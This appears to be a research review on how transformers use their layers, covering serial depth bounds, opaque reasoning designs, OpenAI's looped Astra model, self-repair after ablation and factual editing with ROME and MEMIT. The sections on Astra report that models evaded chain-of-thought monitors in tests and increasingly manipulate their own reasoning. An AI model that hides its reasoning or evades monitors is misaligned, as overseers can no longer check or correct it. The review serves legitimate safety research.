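Suppose the feed-forward steps in layers 12 to 20 of a 32-layer model hold the facts about capitals. If "France" is in the residual stream by layer 10, one of those layers can add "Paris". If "France" appears only at layer 22, those layers have already run, and the model would need a second copy of the fact in a later layer.

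Any chain of dependent steps has to move up through the layers, whichever token positions it passes through, so using other positions doesn't get around the limit. Attention in layer 23 can read what layers 1 to 22 wrote at earlier positions, but not what layer 23 or any later layer wrote there.

Writing a token lifts the limit. If the model first writes "France", the word enters the next forward pass at layer 1, and all 32 layers are available for the second lookup. Csordás and colleagues describe chain of thought as a form of recurrence in which the model must turn its state into a discrete symbol at each step. People can read that symbol, and with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, it carries at most 17 bits from the last layer back to the first.

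The limit applies to steps that depend on each other, not to the total amount of work. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because a model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) reviews theoretical work on this difference. A fixed-depth transformer can do in one pass only what circuits with few successive steps can do. Under widely believed conjectures, such circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently, including a standard form of planning. These theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't identify a task that a particular 80-layer model must fail.

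### Tests that found no extra depth for harder problems

If a model solves problems step by step through its layers, harder problems should use more layers, and later steps should happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for both effects.

A test called residual erasure replaces one token's state at one layer with an average state from many maths problems, leaves the other tokens alone, and measures how much the probabilities of the answer change. The layer at which the effect fades shows when the model has finished using that token. A model that worked out 4 + 7 + 5 from left to right would use the 5 in later layers than the 4 and the 7. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, all the tokens of an arithmetic problem mattered about equally up to the middle layers, and erasing them after that had little effect. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but the second half of the layers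 again showed no sign of useful steps.

These were single examples. The test also cannot show how the model uses a token's information after attention has copied it to another position, because it erases only the original.

For a more systematic test, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score. They skipped each layer $\ell$ in turn and measured the effect $e_\ell$ on later layers at later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by these effects:

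$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

If only layers 10 and 30 had an effect, of sizes 3 and 1 respectively, the score would be (30 + 30)/4 = 15. If the two effects were equal, it would be 20. They computed scores for MATH, a set of maths problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE, a set of questions with a known number of hops, using 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

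Hu and colleagues compared three tests that differ widely in difficulty: HellaSwag, GSM8K and the 2024 AIME. The table shows the layer at which their base models switched from building features to refining the output, according to two of the rules for measuring effective depth.

| Model | Layers | Cosine rule: HellaSwag / GSM8K / AIME | Lens KL rule: HellaSwag / GSM8K / AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 16 / 16 / 16 | 20 / 22 / 23 |
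| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 16 / 11 / 16 | 23 / 23 / 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 / 30 / 30 | 40 / 40 / 42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 / 46 / 46 | 60 / 57 / 59 |

By the cosine rule, the two largest models switched three layers later on the maths tests than on HellaSwag. AIME problems are far harder than GSM8K problems but did not delay the switch any further, so the shift may come from the difference between everyday English and maths rather than from difficulty. It may also be noise, because the 32-billion-parameter model switched earlier on maths by the lens rule, and the 7-billion-parameter model switched five layers earlier by the cosine rule on GSM8K alone.

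The transformer architecture doesn't seem to make models use their depth in a fixed way. Csordás and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on synthetic maths problems, and in all of them later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was stronger in a design that shares parameters across layers, and models used more of their layers when they were trained to predict only the answer and not the question. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model mostly failed to produce the same pattern. Learning to predict all kinds of text may therefore fix how a model uses its layers, and later training may not easily undo it. Csordás and colleagues warn that designs that reason in their internal states won't benefit from more internal steps if the training objective causes the fixed use of depth, though they might if the architecture causes it.

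### A test with family stories

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) got a partly different result with a more controlled task. They generated short stories about family relations. In a two-hop story, for example, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Longer stories have up to ten such links. The answer is always one of 14 single-token words, so the model has to find it in one forward pass. They tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories of each length.

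First, they applied the logit lens at the last position. In every model, family words became highly probable about two-thirds of the way through the layers, earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to appear at the same layer regardless of the story's length. In some of the largest models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to appear several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

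The number of layers can't explain the difference between small and large models. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, but only the larger one showed the effect. The smaller models also solved few of the stories, and there is no reason to expect a model to use more layers on the harder version of a task if it can't do that version.

An answer in the middle layers doesn't always reach the output. On ten-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning's top token was the right answer up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where it was often a blank to be filled in. Curth and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they didn't use the model's chat format.

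Their second method was activation patching. They took stories containing only brothers and sisters and changed one relation, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the correct answer changed too. They then ran the altered story but restored the original state at one position in one layer. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. The recovery is

$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}\right)$$

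If $\Delta$ is 4 for the original story, −2 for the altered one and 1 after patching, the recovery is 0.5. High recovery at the changed word means that its information has not yet moved to later positions, or that the last position still reads it from there. High recovery at the last position means that the information has reached that position.

In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers. It also reached the last position earlier on average, but not in stories with more varied relations. Pretrained models therefore seem to handle longer chains by starting to combine information sooner, rather than by finishing later.

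Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. When they used LoRA to adjust only the attention steps, the models learned the task, kept their general language ability and could solve longer stories than they had trained on. Easy answers still appeared in no earlier layers than hard ones. When they adjusted all the weights, hard answers appeared in later layers than easy ones, especially in the larger models, and the models used far more of their layers to combine information. However, these models lost their general language ability entirely and did worse on longer stories, possibly because they had learned to use all their layers on stories of the training length and had none left for longer ones.

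Patching showed that both kinds of fine-tuned model used more layers for longer chains. The models also computed relations before reaching the question, so some of the reasoning took place at earlier tokens rather than at the position that produced the answer.

### Why the results differ

Averaging over tokens could hide a real effect. Suppose a hard problem has a 400-token solution, in which 20 tokens need a difficult calculation and finish eight layers later than they would in an easy problem. The other 380 tokens are words such as "therefore" and finish at the same layer in both problems. The average shifts by only 20 × 8/400 = 0.4 layers. A competition problem can also be hard because its solution is long or needs a clever idea, even if no single token is harder to produce. Curth and colleagues think that loosely defined difficulty and averaging over many tokens kept Hu and colleagues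 from seeing the effect.

They make a similar point about the depth score, but it applies less well there. Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect across later tokens before averaging over layers, so a rare deep computation should have raised the score. A bigger problem is that the score counts only effects on later tokens. If a model does the last hop in its upper layers and immediately uses the result to pick the next token, the score may miss that hop.

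The tasks also differ. MQuAKE asks for facts that a model has to retrieve from its weights, and the model may guess the answer from association. The Statue of Liberty, France and Paris often occur together, so a model could answer correctly without a second step. In the family stories, all the facts are in the prompt and a model can combine them in parallel. It could join ten relations in four rounds by working in pairs, instead of taking nine sequential steps. Many links also leave the relation unchanged, because a brother's brother is usually another brother. A ten-hop story is therefore much less than five times as deep as a two-hop one, so a small shift in the layers used is about what we should expect, even from a model that works step by step.

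Pretrained models probably adapt their use of layers somewhat, at least when the whole answer has to fit in one token. The effect amounts to several layers, and it is clearest in models so heavily trained for one task that they can no longer do anything else.

### Opaque serial depth

These experiments measure what models do, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask how much computation a model's design would allow. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read. In a standard language model, people can read the tokens.

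Counting layers would be a natural measure, but it isn't obvious what counts as a layer in a new design, or whether an attention step should count for more than a simple multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuits. A circuit breaks a computation into gates, each of which does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A network's depth is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit $C$ that computes the same function $f_\theta$:

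$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

"Reasonably sized" means the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the number of parameters. This limit matters because a giant table listing the output for every possible input would be very shallow.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but the depth of any valid circuit is an upper bound on the depth of the shallowest one. The method traces every path back from a readable output until it reaches readable inputs. Each simple operation adds 1 to the length of a path. A sum of $n$ numbers adds $\log_2 n$, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs. The length of the longest path is the bound.

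Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes 1 step to multiply its input and 1 to apply a nonlinear function, for a total of 2. Each unit in the second takes 1 step to multiply its four inputs in parallel, 2 to add the results and 1 to apply the function, for a total of 4. The output takes 1 step to multiply and 2 to add four numbers, for a total of 3. The whole network therefore takes 9 steps.

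They did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context:

| Model | Upper bound | At maximum context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

The length of the text has little effect on the number of steps. For the largest model, a context of 131,072 tokens adds 340 steps, or 3%. That model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

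An automatic version of the method takes seconds and gives bounds about 28% higher than calculations by hand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it on a mixture-of-experts model, a design that runs only some of its feed-forward units for each token. The model used 11 billion parameters per token and had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same method. They conclude that this design probably lowers depth, but part of the gap arises because the model they chose had 28 layers and Gemma has 48.

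### What counts as readable

Someone has to decide which points in the computation people can read, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a specific rule. They wrote the paper at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Under their rule, an output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

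- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Its possible values are still the ones from that training, with no new symbols or continuous vectors added.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the output as a different kind of data.

They add that training must not send gradients, the signals that adjust weights, from later steps back through the output. Otherwise, training could turn the tokens into a private code.

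Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change a token's status, even if it makes the chain of thought impossible to follow. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule so that developers can work out a model's depth before training it. A low depth figure therefore doesn't guarantee a readable chain of thought, so they recommend measuring readability separately.

They also simplify the gates, letting each one compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a stream of $d$ numbers and a context of $S$ tokens, the depth is roughly

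$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 80 layers, a stream of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens comes to 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the width of the stream raises this to 7,200, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 13,760. This is why Sheffield and colleagues find a strong correlation between their measure and the number of layers in open-weight models.

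Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are exceptions, with much more depth per layer than standard transformers. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat worrying in Kimi K3, which replaces some of its attention with a mechanism that carries a running state from token to token. They attribute DeepSeek V4 Pro's result to a flaw in their definition, which counts a long series of very small calculations as substantial reasoning.

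The depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years. None that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Developers have instead increased the number of steps that build on earlier ones by having models write longer chains of thought, which people can at least try to read.

### Designs that reason without text

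A developer could raise opaque depth much faster by letting a model pass internal states from its last layer back to its first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how the bound grows for different designs, with $D$ for the size of the internal state and $T_{\text{cot}}$ for the number of reasoning steps:

| Design | What it carries forward | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
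| Recurrent network | A hidden state, from token to token within each layer | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Latent chain of thought | The final state, fed back into the first layer | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Opaque memory kept between queries | Stored activations | No fixed limit |

COCONUT, a latent chain-of-thought design from Meta, feeds the model's final state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. If the 80-layer model above took 1,000 steps this way, its depth would rise from 6,880 to 6.88 million, about 400 times the highest figure for an open-weight model that reasons in text. Some designs keep discrete tokens but invent new ones with no human meaning, so Sheffield and colleagues count these designs as equally opaque.

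A looped transformer, a milder case, runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Looping the whole 80-layer model four times would give a depth of 27,520. One variant lets layers at different loops share the stored attention data from earlier tokens. This makes it far deeper, because a chain of hidden steps can run from each token to the next, so the depth grows with the length of the text.

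Developers can train a model to do several steps of its usual chain of thought in one forward pass. The model then writes less and does more hidden computation, but the bound on how long that hidden computation can be stays the same.

### OpenAI's statement about its current models

A public dispute over these distinctions began in September 2026, after The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used looping, which it called recurrent depth. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, Kahn (2026) reports that several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

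OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered in a post on X that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the post in full, and Sheffield and colleagues quote that sentence. Pachocki discussed monitoring at length in *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website a few days later, but did not repeat the figure.

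Outsiders can't convert this ratio into an actual depth, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs instead report depth as a multiple of a model whose design is public. They also think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and the statement would still be true.

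Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping and adding layers both add hidden computation before the next token, so looping isn't inherently worse. A 32-layer model that runs twice has about the same serial depth as a 64-layer model that runs once. But a company might be able to add loops to a finished model more easily than layers. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, called the number of loops a possible "dial" that OpenAI could have set low for now.

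It is unclear whether adding more loops would improve performance. The published looped model Huginn has run with 64 loops, but larger models since then use two to four, according to a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the post's author. If performance stops improving after the first few loops, companies will have little reason to add more.

### Upper bounds and actual reasoning

In the 80-layer example, most of each layer's 86 steps go into adding up long lists of numbers, so a bound of several thousand steps does not mean that the model does several thousand steps of reasoning before each token. The count also depends on the method used. Fabien Roger, whose estimate the post about Astra cites, puts a forward pass of GPT-3 at about 400 serial operations. The Redwood formula gives about 8,000 for the same model, with its 96 layers, stream of 12,288 numbers and context of 2,048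 tokens. Step counts are therefore useful for comparing models only when they come from the same method.

The bound can also be too loose to rule anything out. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the same post, asked experts on circuit complexity about this kind of argument. They said that limiting a circuit's depth achieves little unless the limit is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds is too high. The theorems about hard problems don't show that a model with today's depth can't plan something harmful in a single pass.

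Only experiments on trained models can provide evidence of actual hidden reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did mental arithmetic while copying out a sentence, and they showed that the model used such hidden steps by swapping them. These examples involve two or three steps, far fewer than the number of layers.

Another approach measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for Astra to have a 50% success rate under these conditions. The range is 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The post describes this as a rough guess, because Astra did so well on the longer tasks in the existing test that a reliable figure would need new tasks. It would still be a marked acceleration over earlier models.

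This measures ability, which can rise without any increase in depth if a model knows more facts, recognises a problem it has effectively seen before, or does more of the work in parallel. In the essay, Pachocki says OpenAI has become less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring partly because better pretraining makes models "much smarter" even when they write no reasoning. Pachocki's other reasons are that models increasingly mix reasoning with communication and tool use, and are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may also have contributed in Astra's case, but say the cause is unclear.

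The ability to reason silently also does not show that a model uses it to avoid oversight. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors, mostly when they were told to try in tests. It found no evidence that they hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But if the time-horizon estimate is roughly right, those could include tasks that take a person half an hour.

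## Disabling or editing a single layer

A model may take several steps of reasoning before it writes a word. The two simplest ways to fix a faulty step inside the model are to disable the layer that seems responsible or to edit that layer's weights. Disabling a layer often changes the answer less than the layer's own contribution would suggest, because later layers compensate for its absence. An edit can change the answer much more, because it can make the layer's output far larger than normal.

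### The Hydra effect

A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's answer. Ablation measures the total effect, which is how far that logit falls when researchers disable the layer and let the rest of the model run. The total effect should normally be larger, because later layers also lose an input they may depend on.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the opposite for most prompts and layers. They studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. To ablate an attention step, they replaced its output with what it had produced for other prompts.

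After an ablation, a later attention step often contributed more to the answer. In one example, the researchers ablated attention in layer 18, and attention in layer 20 took over part of its role. Late feed-forward steps normally push the top answer down, and they did so less after an ablation.

When a middle layer was disabled, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer adds 2 to the logit of "New", disabling it lowers that logit by only about 0.6. Attention accounted for more of the reaction when the disabled layer was early, but when layer 23 was disabled, nearly all of it came from feed-forward steps.

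Dropout can't explain this, because the developers trained the model without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components, which would favor models that still work when a component fails. They measured only the logit of the answer, so the later layers may have restored that logit without restoring anything else the disabled layer had written to the stream.

### Rescaling and erasing

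Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the mechanism. They ablated single attention heads in several families of models, mostly on ordinary text, and defined self-repair as

$$\text{repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Repair occurred for many late heads, but it was partial and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

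Repair occurred even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or feed-forward step comes after the ablated head. What does come after it is the final normalisation. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. With $S$ and $S'$ for that number before and after the ablation, the change in the logit is

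$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the stream so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most.

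Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that partly erase a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by only 0.3. A few neurons account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most active one repaired at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts, so removing a fixed handful of them would not switch off self-repair.

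Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more general idea they call iterative inference. In this view, the stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer acts to reduce the draft's error. If one layer fails to do a job, a later layer that can do it still has the chance. This would fit the evidence for ensemble averaging in upper layers. Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the idea, including that some basic kinds of attention head don't seem to get repaired at all.

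### Repair or standing opposition

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of what looks like repair is already happening in the intact model. An ablation compares only two conditions, with and without a component, so it can't show whether a backup switched on or an opposing influence weakened. They therefore varied the signal gradually.

They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a "dose" $\lambda$ of their normal signal, where 1 is the intact model, 0 is halfway between the two paired statements, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. Then they measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the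 correct verdict. Most followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the connection. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The paper calls the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. The other 16 passed the core's signal on. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well.

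The output of a backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat until the signal gets weak, then jump. The straight lines are good evidence against that kind of backup, but they don't rule out one that grows in proportion to the loss. The stronger evidence is that the main examples were already pushing against the correct verdict in the intact model. When the researchers reversed the core's signal far enough, these components pushed toward the correct verdict, as a counterweight should.

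The study covers one task at one token position, and only components whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general. In a separate test, GPT-2 Small had to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Seven of ten heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. Removing a signal shortens the stream, but replacing it with its opposite may not, so this result may not conflict with the earlier 30%.

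### Judging a layer's importance

These explanations have different consequences for someone who wants to disable a behaviour. In this made-up example, layer A adds 1 unit towards an answer, and layer B responds to A in one of two ways:

| | B is a backup | B is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Without A | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Without B | 1 | 1 |
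| Without both | 0 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the total by 0.3 in both columns, although A's direct effect is 1. If B is a backup, most of the behaviour survives, and stopping it requires finding and disabling B as well. If B is a counterweight, removing A is enough, and the ablation result of 0.3 correctly measures what A adds to the output, while the direct effect overstates it. Disabling B in the intact model distinguishes the two cases, because it changes nothing if B is a backup and strengthens the behaviour if B is a counterweight.

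Rescaling, by contrast, comes from the ablation itself. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed during an ablation, or at least not zeroing a component's output, since that changes the length of the residual stream most.

All of these may happen at once. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't show that a layer had no part in a behaviour, and neither does its harmless removal in a pruning study. Most ablations still have some effect, so they can usually identify the most important components. Estimates for components of moderate importance are much less reliable.

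### Causal tracing and a one-layer edit

Editing usually starts with a search for the layer that holds a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing for this purpose. It is the noise-and-restore test that ROME uses to choose a layer. The noise covers only the subject, here "Statue of Liberty", and the researchers restore one state at a time, at one token and one layer. The effect of a state is the answer's probability with that state restored, minus its probability in the noisy run:

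$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{New}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{New})$$

Noise lowered the probability of the right answer in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token ("Liberty" in this example) brought back 8.7 points. Feed-forward steps mattered far more than attention at that token. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies them to the end of the prompt.

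Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix of one feed-forward step as a lookup table. The input to this matrix is a key $k$, which here identifies the Statue of Liberty, and the output is a value $v$, which holds facts about it. To get a stable key, ROME averages over texts in which different words precede the subject. It then searches for the value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", while keeping the model's general idea of the statue about the same. Finally it changes the matrix $W$ so that the key $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

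$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text and steers the change away from them.

In a two-dimensional case where $C$ has no effect, suppose the statue's key is $(1, 0)$ and $W$ turns it into $(3, 0)$, with the first number standing for New York and the second for Paris. The edit should give $(0, 3)$, so $\Lambda$ is $(-3, 3)$. A subject with the key $(0, 1)$ doesn't overlap with the statue, so the edit doesn't affect it. A similar landmark with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ gets 60% of the change, which lowers its New York number by 1.8 and raises its Paris number by 1.8. This is why tests of editing also include questions about neighbouring facts.

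### Dividing the change among layers

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends ROME to several layers and thousands of facts. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, it edits layers 3 to 8. The method first finds the state $z$ that the stream should have after the last edited layer, $\ell^*$, for the model to give the new answer. Then it works upwards. At each layer $\ell$, it compares $z$ with the current state $h_{\ell^*}$ and assigns that layer a share of the gap:

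$$r_\ell = \frac{z - h_{\ell^*}}{\ell^* - \ell + 1}$$

Suppose the gap is 12 units. Layer 3 is the first of six layers, so its share is 12/6 = 2. If the gap then shrinks to 10, layer 4's share is 10/5 = 2, and each later layer also adds 2 if the pattern holds. But changing layer 3 also changes what the layers above it do. If they partly cancel the change and the gap falls only to 11, layer 4's share is 11/5 = 2.2. MEMIT runs the model again after editing each layer to recompute the gap, and layer 8's share is whatever remains.

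MEMIT's advantage over ROME shows when there are many edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT produced the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ROME. For rephrased questions, the figures were 89.7% and 19.6%. ROME also reduced accuracy on unrelated facts from 27.0% to 0.9%, while MEMIT left it at 26.6%.

MEMIT made its edits together and ROME made them one after another, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using several layers. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested both methods on GPT-J, editing one fact at a time. The model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT, though MEMIT's new edits succeeded somewhat less often than ROME's. Spreading the change across layers seems to help, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*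 (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 3 8B, repeated edits with either method make the edited weights larger and less numerically stable, which harms both the edits and the model's general abilities.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME and MEMIT edit layers chosen from tracing results averaged over many facts. If the reasoning behind this choice is right, editing a fact should work best at the layer where tracing locates it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

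Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that these methods edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME could still change them. At its default layer, layer 6, it achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. Facts that tracing located more strongly at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

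Hase and colleagues then tested how well they could predict an edit's success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from that one layer. The 94.7% therefore doesn't show that success depends on choosing the layer precisely.

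The researchers also tested deleting facts, since knowing where a fact is might help more with deleting it than with replacing it. They tested strengthening facts and other variants too, and used four editing methods, two of which changed five layers at once. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts and other measures of success. All of these tests used simple facts and models with at most 6 billion parameters.

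Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The new results fit an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact, but they undermine the use of tracing to choose a layer to edit.

### One good layer for most facts

If facts are spread over many layers, the best layer to edit might differ from one fact to the next. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* by editing each fact at every layer in turn with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best on average, which they call a golden layer.

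The experiments used GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, with five sets of facts for each model. In six of the 15 comparisons, there was no statistically significant difference between using the fixed layer and using the best layer for each fact. Most of the other gaps were small. On one set of facts, for example, GPT-2 XL scored 98.9% with the fixed layer and 99.7% with the best layer for each fact. The biggest losses were on WikiBio, a set based on biographies, where using the fixed layer lowered the score from 89% to 83% in GPT-2 XL and from 93% to 85% in Gemma.

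The good layers to edit were much the same across sets of facts, but their position varied between models. Datta and colleagues therefore propose a quick way to find them. For a sample of facts, the method calculates two changes to each layer's weights, one that would make the old answer more likely and one that would make the new answer more likely. It picks the layer where the two changes are most closely aligned. In nearly all their tests, editing the chosen layers worked better overall than editing those chosen by causal tracing.

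They take the existence of such layers as a sign that the knowledge relevant to editing isn't spread evenly. The results of Hase and colleagues make that hard to accept without more evidence. A layer can be a good place to write a new answer for reasons unrelated to where the old one is stored. It may come late enough that the model has already identified the subject, and early enough for attention to carry the result to the end of the prompt.

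### Overriding an answer without removing its cause

Suppose 32 layers each add 1 unit towards "New York". The fact is spread as evenly as possible, and disabling one layer leaves 31 units. But if an editor makes that layer add 40 units towards "Paris" instead, the model will answer "Paris", because the other layers still add only 31 units towards "New York".

If the same 32 units are spread over 128 layers, each layer writes a quarter of a unit. Disabling one layer then has even less effect, as in the toy calculation for ensemble averaging. The edit works as well as it did in the smaller model, because 40 units still exceed the 31.75 units from the other layers. Greater depth could therefore make a behaviour much harder to remove by disabling a layer, but no harder to override by editing one. The edit might disturb more of the model's other behaviour, however, because 40 units is 40 times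 what a layer normally writes in the first model and 160 times what a layer writes in the second.

Self-repair does not necessarily prevent this kind of edit from working. ROME chooses its new value by running the rest of the model and checking the final answer, so the value already accounts for any later layers that counteract the edit.

The difference matters for safety because an override leaves the original computation in place. In the example, the edit acts only when the key for the Statue of Liberty appears at the edited layer. A question about famous sights in New York Harbor may not trigger the edit, because it doesn't mention the statue. Even the "erasure" that Hase and colleagues tested only means making the model less likely to give a certain answer. A model edited to stop explaining how to make a weapon could therefore pass the same tests and still contain the knowledge.

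Facts are also unusually easy to edit, because the subject's name provides a key. It isn't clear what the key would be for a general tendency, such as hiding information from users.

### Rephrased questions and related facts

An edit that only changes the answer to one exact prompt is of little use. In the tests by Datta and colleagues, edits to layers chosen by their method carried over fairly well to other wordings but poorly to related questions:

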